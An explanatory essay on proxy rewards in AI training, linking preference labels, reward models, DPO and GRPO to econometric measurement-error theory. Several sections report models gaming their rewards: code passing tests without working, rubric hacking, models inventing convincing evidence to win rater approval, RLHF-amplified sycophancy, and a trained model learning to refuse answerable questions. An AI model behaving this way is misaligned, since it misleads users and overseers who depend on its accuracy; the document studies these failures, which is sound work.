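# Choosing a measurable stand-in for what we want when training AI systems

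## Training targets and the goals they stand in for

Developers train AI systems on quantities that a person or a program can score, and these are seldom exactly what the developers want. For example, a company may want an assistant that gives correct, useful answers. It cannot directly measure the correctness and usefulness of every answer the assistant writes during training, so it trains on something it can collect, such as which of two answers a human rater prefers. Economists call an imperfect stand-in of this kind a proxy, and clinical researchers call it a surrogate. Both fields have methods for estimating the error a stand-in introduces and correcting for it. The same methods apply to AI training, with the complication that training changes the behaviour the stand-in measures.

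In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct. But the training label records only that choice, so it would be the same if the rater had known nothing about South African politics and simply liked the longer, more careful reply.

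### The intended objective, the stand-in and the error

The intended objective, V, is how well a response achieves what the developers want, as scored by the best feasible or imaginable measurement. The stand-in, S, is the measurable quantity they use in its place. The error for a response is S minus V. If a panel of experts with unlimited time would give an answer 4 out of 10, and the training score on the same scale is 7, the error is 3.

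The idea of defining V as the result of a measurement comes from econometrics. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, define the concept a researcher wants to measure by the procedure the researcher would use "if time and resources were no constraint". This definition is practical because a developer can obtain V, at some expense, for at least a few responses. It doesn't specify who should do the measuring. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they built InstructGPT, an early assistant of this kind, at OpenAI. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless model and trained it on the choices of about 40 contractors. They report that this aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

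According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution, and it still uses crowd workers for "preference selection".

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, separate defining a concept from observing it, which means applying the definition case by case. Error can enter at either step. A scoring guide for raters that leaves out honesty is a faulty definition, however carefully the raters follow it, and hurried raters make faulty observations even with a good guide. S minus V includes both kinds of error.

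### Preference labels and reward models

To collect a preference label, a developer gives the model a prompt, samples two responses, and asks a rater which is better. Liu and colleagues point out that people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer. An AI judge can replace the rater at lower cost.

Labels exist only for the pairs that someone compared, while training needs a score for every new response. Developers therefore fit a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in one that returns a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. To connect these numbers to choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

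P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Dividing through by the numerator turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when d is 1, and 88% when d is 2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

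The formula uses only the difference d, so comparisons cannot determine the level of the scores. A reward model that gives two answers 3 and 1 predicts the same choices as one that gives them 103 and 101. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the free constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. So if an answer to a medical question scores 5 and a poem scores 2, that does not show that the medical answer was better. For a reward model, S minus V is meaningful only once someone has put both on a common scale. The safer quantity is how much further apart S places two answers to the same prompt than V does.

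Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. They then used its scores to train InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the input, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. A stand-in built from preferences can therefore capture much of the intended objective, though some of the improvement came from also training InstructGPT on human-written demonstrations.

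### Outcome-based rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without raters. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is an outcome-based reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

The check is easy to run and has almost none of the noise in human judgement, but it is still a stand-in. Someone who asks for a sorting function wants one that sorts every list, but the tests cover only the lists their author thought of. If V is also 1 or 0, the error is 1 for code that passes without working, −1 for working code that fails a badly written test, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues add that such rewards capture a narrow part of quality and omit helpfulness, safety and style. A reliable check also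 does not settle what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length as things a developer might want to score besides correctness.

For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers now write rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one and combines into a score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons in text before scoring. The model being trained acts as that judge. A rubric makes the stand-in easier to read and criticise, but it is still a stand-in for the goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case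 where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

### What training does with the stand-in

A language model in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before the training step in question. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

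average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r is the stand-in's score, and the average is over prompts and the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), so it is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

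This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that rises exponentially with the score, then rescales them. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference policy gives 90% and 10% of the time, and the rarer one scores one point higher. The rarer answer's probability rises to 23% with β = 1, to 45% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities because the constant cancels against Z(x), so it doesn't matter here that Bradley-Terry leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Actual training runs only approximate the solution.

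Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, uses the solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward r gives β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of each rater's choice depends only on the policy and the reference policy. The developer can then adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices more probable. The preference labels are still the stand-in, and any errors in them remain.

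Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps an explicit score but compares each answer with others to the same question. The model being trained writes a group of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers pass a test, each pass counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58, and training makes the passes more likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, the model learns nothing from the question. The group mean replaces the second large network that earlier methods needed to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model, whereas later systems often use a pass-or-fail check.

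### The parallel with econometrics, and where it breaks

Ludwig and colleagues consider a researcher who wants to know how the policy topics of bills in the United States Congress relate to the party of their sponsors. An expert could supply V by reading each bill, but that would take too long for thousands of bills, so the researcher has a language model label them and uses those labels, S, in a regression. Errors in the labels pass into the estimated coefficient. When Ludwig and colleagues varied the model and the wording of the prompt in applications to finance and political economy, coefficients changed in size, statistical significance and even sign. Similarly, an AI developer has S for every response and V for a few at most. The developer trains on S, so errors in S pass into the trained model's policy.

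The bills stay the same whatever label the economist gives them, but training changes which responses occur, making those with high S more common. Since the score equals V plus the error, the factor exp(r/β) in the solution is exp(V/β) times exp(error/β), so a point of overrating increases an answer's weight as much as a point of quality does. If the two earlier answers, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, are equally good, the rarer one's extra point is pure error. The average error is then 0.1 before training, 0.45 after training with β = 0.5, and almost 1 after training with β = 0.1. It rises only because the rarer answer becomes more common, since each answer's score stays the same.

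For any policy one can therefore write

average error after training = average error before + change from the new mix of responses

A developer can estimate the first term in advance, on a fixed set of prompts and responses (the audit distribution). The second term depends on prompts and the trained policy's responses to them (the policy-induced distribution), and some of those responses may have been rare or absent in the original data. Liu and colleagues conclude that good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after training. If the second term grows fast enough, further training raises S but lowers V, which is called overoptimisation.

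Economists have also dealt with data that change in response to predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and therefore the outcome it was meant to predict. They note that the usual theory of machine learning ignored this feedback by assuming that a model's predictions could not alter the data. Morgenstern's forecaster has to guess how the public will react. AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they have both the old policy and the new one and can sample from either.

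Applying the economists' methods to training involves three tasks. The first is detecting the error. The developer needs gold labels, which are costly measurements he treats as the true value of V, for a small set of cases where he also has S. This set is called a validation subsample. Ludwig and colleagues argue that without one, a researcher cannot assess how large the errors are or what pattern they follow.

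When gold labels are missing for the responses that matter, the task is to bound V by stating how wrong S could plausibly be and working out the range of values V could then take.

Correcting means using the measured errors to adjust an estimate, or the training itself. Dell and Rambachan explain that a randomly drawn validation sample can support valid estimates even when the machine's labels are arbitrarily biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. They train on many labels from an AI judge and subtract an estimate of the judge's bias. That estimate comes from a smaller set of human labels, reweighted to resemble the responses that the judge labelled. Such corrections rely on a transport assumption, that the relation between S and V in the validation subsample also holds where the developer applies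 the correction. The developer needs separate evidence for this assumption if the subsample was collected before training and training has since changed the policy.

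## Random, systematic and differential error

How much harm the errors in a stand-in do depends more on what the errors vary with than on their size. If raters score answers too high or too low at random, their mistakes average out over enough answers, but if they score long answers too high, the model learns to write long answers. Econometricians have names for these patterns and formulas for their effects.

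### Conditions for a good proxy

Bellemare (2015), in *‘Metrics Monday*, quotes a common definition of a good proxy from Wikipedia, which requires a close correlation with the variable of interest. Wooldridge, in a graduate econometrics textbook, sets two stricter conditions. Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of schooling raises wages, but suspects that more able people stay in school longer and earn more. She cannot observe ability, so she adds IQ scores to the regression as a proxy.

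The first condition is redundancy: if she could control for ability itself, IQ would add no further information about wages. The second concerns the part of ability that IQ fails to predict. In the equation

ability = θ₀ + θ₁ × IQ + r

the remainder r must be uncorrelated with schooling and with everything else in the wage regression. Otherwise the estimate for schooling still includes some of the effect of ability.

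In Wooldridge's data on 935 working men, adding IQ to the regression lowers the estimated return to a year of schooling from about 6.5% to 5.4%. We would expect a drop if abler men stay in school longer. But the regression can't show whether r is uncorrelated with schooling, so 5.4% could still be too high.

A reward model's scores could likewise correlate closely with answer quality and still fail the second condition. Suppose that, among answers with the same score, the confident ones are worse on average. The scores then overrate confident answers, and training on them will encourage confidence.

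Wooldridge distinguishes a proxy, which is merely associated with something unobserved, from an imperfect measure of a well-defined quantity such as annual income. V is defined as the result of a measurement, even if we can only imagine making it, so S minus V is a measurement error in Wooldridge's sense.

### Error in an explanatory variable

The simplest kind of measurement error is classical error. *Modeling Earnings Measurement Error* (Brownstone and Valletta, 1996) lists the usual assumptions: the error averages zero, has constant variance, and is unrelated to the true value, to the other variables in the analysis, and to the same person's errors at other times.

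Even classical error causes bias when it affects an explanatory variable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether better answers keep users subscribed for longer. The true relation is y = α + βV + v, where y is the length of a subscription, V is the quality of the answers, and v collects all other influences. The developer only has a noisy score S = V + e, and regresses y on that. The slope of a regression is a covariance divided by a variance:

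slope = Cov(S, y) / Var(S) = β × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

The noise e is unrelated to V and v, so it adds to the denominator but not the numerator. The fraction that multiplies β is called the attenuation factor. If V has variance 4 and e has variance 1, the factor is 0.8, and a true effect of ten days per point of quality appears as eight. Collecting more data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

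Wooldridge also describes the opposite case, where the error is uncorrelated with the score S and therefore correlated with V. The slope is then correct. This can happen when S is a good prediction, for example if a reward model scores each type of answer at that type's average quality. So a developer who knows only the size of the errors can't tell whether the estimated effect is too small.

### Error in a training target

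In training, the stand-in corresponds to the dependent variable in a regression, not an explanatory variable. The model learns which features of a response raise its score, much as a regression estimates which explanatory variables raise the dependent variable.

Take one feature W, such as the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let β* be the coefficient from regressing V on W. Regressing S on W instead gives

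β = Cov(S, W) / Var(W) = Cov(V, W) / Var(W) + Cov(e, W) / Var(W) = β* + λ

Here λ is the coefficient from regressing the error on the same feature. Ludwig and colleagues prove this for any number of features and trace the result to work on survey data from 1994. If an extra hundred words add 0.1 points of quality and 0.3 points of error, the score rises by 0.4 points, and three-quarters of that rise is error.

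With classical error, λ is zero, so the coefficient is right on average but less precise. Such error doesn't bias the training objective either. A policy's average score is its average V plus its average error, so if the error averages zero for every response, policies rank in the same order by average S as by average V. The developer needs more samples to see that ranking than if there were no error.

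A tired rater's mistakes vary from one rating to the next. A fixed reward model makes the same error whenever it scores the same response, so scoring the response again doesn't average the error away. These errors may look random across a test set, but the policy can still learn to produce the responses that the reward model scores too high.

Errors that don't average out are systematic, and they come in several forms. Suppose answer A deserves 8 points and answer B, which is longer, deserves 4. The table gives their average scores under different kinds of error.

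| Kind of error | Example | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Raters make random slips | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant | Raters add one point to every answer | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean-reverting | Raters avoid extremes and move each score a quarter of the way towards 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Differential | Raters add five points to long answers | 8 | 9 | −1 |

A constant error cancels out when training compares answers. Mean-reverting error, which is negatively related to the true value, keeps the answers in the same order but shrinks the differences between their scores. In the exact solution to the training problem, shrinking all score differences by a quarter has the same effect as raising β, the penalty on moving away from the reference policy, by a third. The model still shifts toward better answers, but less than it would without the error.

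Differential error varies with some feature of the responses even when their true quality is the same. It can make a worse response score higher than a better one, and the policy can often change that feature.

Wooldridge gives the example of manufacturing firms in Michigan, some of which received grants to train their workers. An economist wants to know whether the grants reduced the share of products that the firms had to scrap. A firm with a grant may underreport its scrap to make the grant look effective. The error then depends on the feature being evaluated, which is whether the firm had a grant, and the regression exaggerates the benefit. A developer who compares a model before and after training faces the same problem if training changes how far the score departs from V.

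### What studies of earnings found

Economists who used survey data on earnings often assumed classical error because they had few ways to check. In *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) could check because a large manufacturing company gave them access to its payroll records, which they treated as the true values. Interviewers asked workers there about their earnings and hours, completing 418 interviews in 1983 and 492 in 1987.

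High earners tended to underreport and low earners to overreport, so the errors were mean-reverting. In a regression of the error on true earnings, both in logarithms, the slope was −0.17 for 1986 and −0.10 for 1982. With a slope of −0.17, log reported earnings rise by only 0.83 for each unit increase in log true earnings, so anything that raises earnings appears to have an effect 17% too small. Classical error would not have caused this bias.

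Mean reversion reduced the bias when earnings were the explanatory variable. For 1986, the variance ratio implied an understatement of 30% under classical assumptions, but the actual understatement was about 24%. For 1982, the figures were 15% and 8%.

One company's workers may not be typical. Bound and Krueger (1991), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared answers to a national survey with Social Security payroll tax records. True differences made up 82% of the variance in reported earnings for men and 92% for women, so the reports were fairly reliable. But the errors were mean-reverting and correlated from one year to the next. Brownstone and Valletta report that a 1994 follow-up to the company study found both properties too.

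Errors like these can affect conclusions about the economy. Kim and Solon (2005) found that allowing for mean-reverting errors suggests real wages follow the business cycle even more closely than recent studies had indicated.

Changes in earnings were harder to measure than levels. In the national data for men below the Social Security earnings ceiling, Bound and colleagues report that error accounted for about 22% of the variance in a single year's earnings but 32% of the variance in the change between two years. True earnings were more strongly correlated across the two years (0.64) than the errors were (0.37), so subtracting one year from the other removed a larger share of the true variation than of the error. Preference labels also depend on differences, so when two answers to a prompt are similar in quality, errors can determine which one is labeled better.

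The company data also contained differential error. A year of schooling raised 1986 earnings by 1.8% in the records but by 2.5% in the interviews. In a regression of the reporting errors on schooling and the other variables, each year of schooling added 0.8 percentage points to the error. The bias formula therefore predicts an interview estimate of about 2.6%, which differs from 2.5% because of rounding and minor discrepancies. Mean reversion alone would have pushed the estimate down, because more educated workers earned more. Using data from the same company, Brownstone and Valletta found that women tended to underreport their earnings in both waves, after accounting for true earnings and other characteristics.

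These patterns changed between 1982 and 1986. For 1982, each additional year with the company went with 1.1% higher pay in the interviews and 1.4% in the records. For 1986, this gap almost disappeared. Bound and colleagues trace the difference largely to unemployment. Many workers lost pay to layoffs in 1982, and some apparently reported what they earned in a typical year. Newer workers were more likely to have been unemployed, so they overreported more. There was no unemployment at the company in 1986. A correction estimated from the 1982 errors would therefore have been wrong for 1986, even at the same company, because the transport assumption would have failed.

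### Pass-or-fail scores

When V and S are both 1 or 0, any error is mean-reverting. A check can score a correct answer too low but never too high, and a wrong answer too high but never too low. A wrong answer that passes is a false positive, and a correct answer that fails is a false negative. If p is a policy's true success rate, FP is the share of wrong answers that pass and FN is the share of correct answers that fail, then

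measured success = p × (1 − FN) + (1 − p) × FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

Error rates of this kind can be high and uneven. Bound and colleagues also asked the workers about past unemployment. The workers failed to report 321 of the 487 spells in the company's records, and reported 45 that did not match the records. They missed 75% of one-week spells, compared with 37% of those lasting 29 weeks or more. An economist who used these answers to compare groups with short and long spells would get the difference wrong.

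Suppose policy A truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and policy B on 50%. The check passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, whichever policy wrote them. A's measured success rate is 52%, with 48% from correct answers and 4% from wrong ones. B's is 45%, with 40% from correct answers and 5% from wrong ones. The errors shrink A's lead from ten points to seven, which is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 times its true size. The better policy still scores higher whenever both policies have the same error rates and the rates for wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers add up to less than 100%. A developer who knows these rates can also correct for the shrinkage.

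Suppose B writes in a style that makes its wrong answers look right, and the check passes 35% of them. B's measured success becomes 57.5%, with 40% from correct answers and 17.5% from wrong ones. B now scores higher than A, although it still fails half its tasks. The order reverses once B's false positive rate exceeds 24%.

The bias formula gives the same result if W is 1 for B and 0 for A. The true coefficient is −10 points. The average error is −8 points for A and +7.5 for B, so λ is 15.5 and the measured coefficient is +5.5. If A is a model before training and B is the same model afterwards, the developer sees an improvement of 5.5 points even though the model has become 10 points worse.

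### Why high accuracy is not enough

Even a very accurate check can produce such a reversal. Suppose policy A succeeds on 60% of tasks and policy B on 59%, and the check's only mistake is to pass 5% of B's wrong answers. B's measured success rate is then about 61%, so B ranks above A. If each policy answers the same number of tasks, the check is right about 99% of the time.

Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this for a language model whose labels are all within some distance δ of the true value. This guarantee limits the bias in an estimate, but the errors can still correlate with the variables under study. For example, if every score is within half a point of V, the measured difference between two policies can be wrong by up to one point. Such scores can reliably rank policies that differ by three points, but not policies that differ by 0.4. Ludwig and colleagues conclude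 that researchers can safely use a model's labels for every possible question only if the labels match the true values everywhere.

This worst-case result shows that an accurate labeller could have harmful errors, not that a typical one does. To see what happens in practice, Ludwig and colleagues varied choices that would make no difference if the labels had no errors.

In one experiment, Ludwig and colleagues used five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, to label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company. They gave each model nine versions of the prompt. Some changed the format of the reply, some told the model to answer as a financial expert or in a similar role, and others told it to think carefully or explain itself. For each combination of model and prompt, they regressed the company's later stock returns on the labels, controlling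 for earlier returns and the model's rating of how strong the news was.

The coefficient on a "positive" label varied widely with the model and prompt. For returns over ten days, the middle 90% of estimates ran from −1.58 to 1.19, while the average return in the sample was 0.59. A researcher who tried only one model and one prompt could have found that good news preceded either lower or higher returns.

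The experiment with congressional bills used the labels as the dependent variable, so the formula β = β* + λ applies directly. Four models labelled 10,000 bills by policy topic under various prompts. Ludwig and colleagues then related each topic to the sponsor's party and ideological score and to the chamber where the bill began. The estimated effect of having a Democratic sponsor on the probability that a bill concerned government operations varied with the model and prompt, with the middle 90% of estimates ranging from −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points.

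Ludwig and colleagues list 15 combinations of a topic and a characteristic of the bill or its sponsor, and this was the only one whose range included both positive and negative values. The sizes of the other estimates still varied. For example, the estimated increase in the probability that a bill was about health when its sponsor was a Democrat ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Models can share the same errors, so agreement between them would not show that they were right. But trained people had already labelled the bills by topic, which gave Ludwig and colleagues a trusted answer to compare with the models' results. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, estimated each coefficient from a model's labels and computed a 95% confidence interval. With GPT-4o's labels, the interval contained the coefficient from the human labels 92% of the time in the median case, close to the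 intended 95%. In the worst 5% of cases, it did so at most 64% of the time. With GPT-5-nano's labels, the corresponding figures were 78% and 39%.

Newer models may make fewer errors, but the same model's labels were nearly harmless for some questions here and badly misleading for others, so a good result on one question doesn't show that the labels will be reliable for another. The bias λ depends on both the labeller and the features under study, so a researcher needs gold labels for cases from the same analysis to estimate λ and subtract it.

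## Errors in preference labels and reward models

Preference labels contain both random and differential errors. A rater or an AI judge may choose the worse of two answers by accident, which is a random error, or because that answer is longer or agrees with the user, which is a differential error.

### What flipped labels do to a reward

Take a pair in which the shorter answer is better by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that without errors 73% of labels would favour it. Now flip a share ε of the labels at random:

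observed share = (1 − ε) × true share + ε × (1 − true share)

With ε at 30%, the shorter answer's share falls from 73% to 59%. The score difference for a given share is the logarithm of its odds, so a reward model trained on these labels learns a lead of about 0.37 points instead of the true lead of 1. As long as ε is below 50%, a true share above 50% stays above 50%, so the better answer still scores higher.

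Suppose instead that the same 30% of labels change, but always from the shorter answer to the longer one. The shorter answer's share falls to 43%, and the longer answer now scores higher.

| True lead of the shorter answer | Learned lead, 30% of labels flipped at random | Learned lead, 30% of labels moved to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

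Random flips shrink the leads, as mean-reverting error does, but only the biased flips create a lead between equally good answers. The longer answer gains 1.39 points, which multiplies the policy's odds of writing it by four when β = 1.

It is hard to tell from a single label whether the rater made a mistake, especially when the two answers are close. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how well anyone could detect a flipped label. Even someone who knew the better answer's true lead, d, and thought a flip as likely as not would misjudge whether the label was flipped 1 / (1 + exp(d)) of the time. That is 27% for a lead of one point and 12% for a lead of two.

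### Raters with limited time and knowledge

Raters often have a few minutes to judge an answer that would take much longer to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model learns from rewards that imitate such judgements. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward learned from people's preferences.) They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, then compared the verdicts with gold labels.

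People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, approval of these wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests raters thought of.

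These are the false positive rates from the pass-or-fail formula, and they differ between the two policies, so the error is differential.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, and the model in training usually received too little of it to determine the answer, so both had to rely mostly on how convincing an argument sounded. When the reviewers fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though they did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check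 it.

The human results still show that people can approve one model's mistakes far more often than another's, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training causes this difference.

### The pull of agreement

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this behaviour to preference labels. It cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters favour responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception and think a correct answer is wrong.

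To find out whether such labels bias the learned reward, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of responses in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters choose the endorsement to log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the mean of these log-odds is positive.

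The average reward for agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer each response, as well as how often the agreeable one wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeable response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so their mean is about −0.09. The reward slightly favours correction on average, although raters lean towards agreement in most pairs.

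Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score, for each prompt, 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. Although the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, a policy trained with these reward models would still learn to repeat many users' mistakes.

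OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

### Choice blindness

The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a noisy measurement of a stable difference in quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead.

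Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

The experiment suggests that many preferences are weak, and that asking raters to explain a label would not reliably catch one recorded the wrong way round. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because the participants had made their choices before the swap. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice, and some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

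Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for only 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mistakes and near-ties could explain some of this disagreement, but some of it comes from lasting differences between people. Wu cites a study that found systematic disagreement in over 30% of examples.

### AI judges

The way someone questions an AI judge can change its verdict. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. The other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but 52% of the time when its first reply had contained only the choice.

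Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. These figures matter for systems in which a judge sees someone else's opinion before its final verdict. They are not ordinary error rates for a judge that labels each pair once, because that judge is under no such pressure.

Judges make errors even without pressure, and how those errors affect training depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

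One artificial grader accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model had trained on this grader's rewards, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The model had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward on the training questions.

Errors about a whole category of question did carry over. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states that it could answer before, though it still named capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions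 it had refused.

To check that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The trained model refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall rate of saying "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the change.

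Similarly, in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded length, the model gave longer answers to new questions.

Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. When one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Training on a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, still made the two models refuse 85% and 95% of the former capitals.

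These experiments used small models, short questions and verdicts on single answers. Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same thing happens in longer, open-ended writing.

### Swapping labels in a reward model's training data

Wu randomly swapped some of the labels on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on them using two base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). On test pairs with unchanged labels, Wu measured how far preferred answers scored above rejected ones on average. This lead halved when about 16% of the training labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The random-flip formula gives a figure between these two, with a small lead halving at 25%.

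Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy remained above 61% with 30% swapped. The calculation with random flips predicts this, since a lead can shrink without changing which answer scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy may therefore not notice that the reward has become much weaker.

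Random swaps did have one systematic effect, making DeBERTa's scores depend more on answer length as the labels carried less information about quality. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. Real errors may well be concentrated in close pairs, because those are the hardest to judge. If so, testing with random swaps could make a reward model look more robust than it is.

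### Which biases can be removed

A bias may be easier to remove from a finished reward model than from the labels. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this with five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked ones. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that reflects length, for example, they averaged h over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction p. They then removed it:

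h without the bias = h − (p · h) × p

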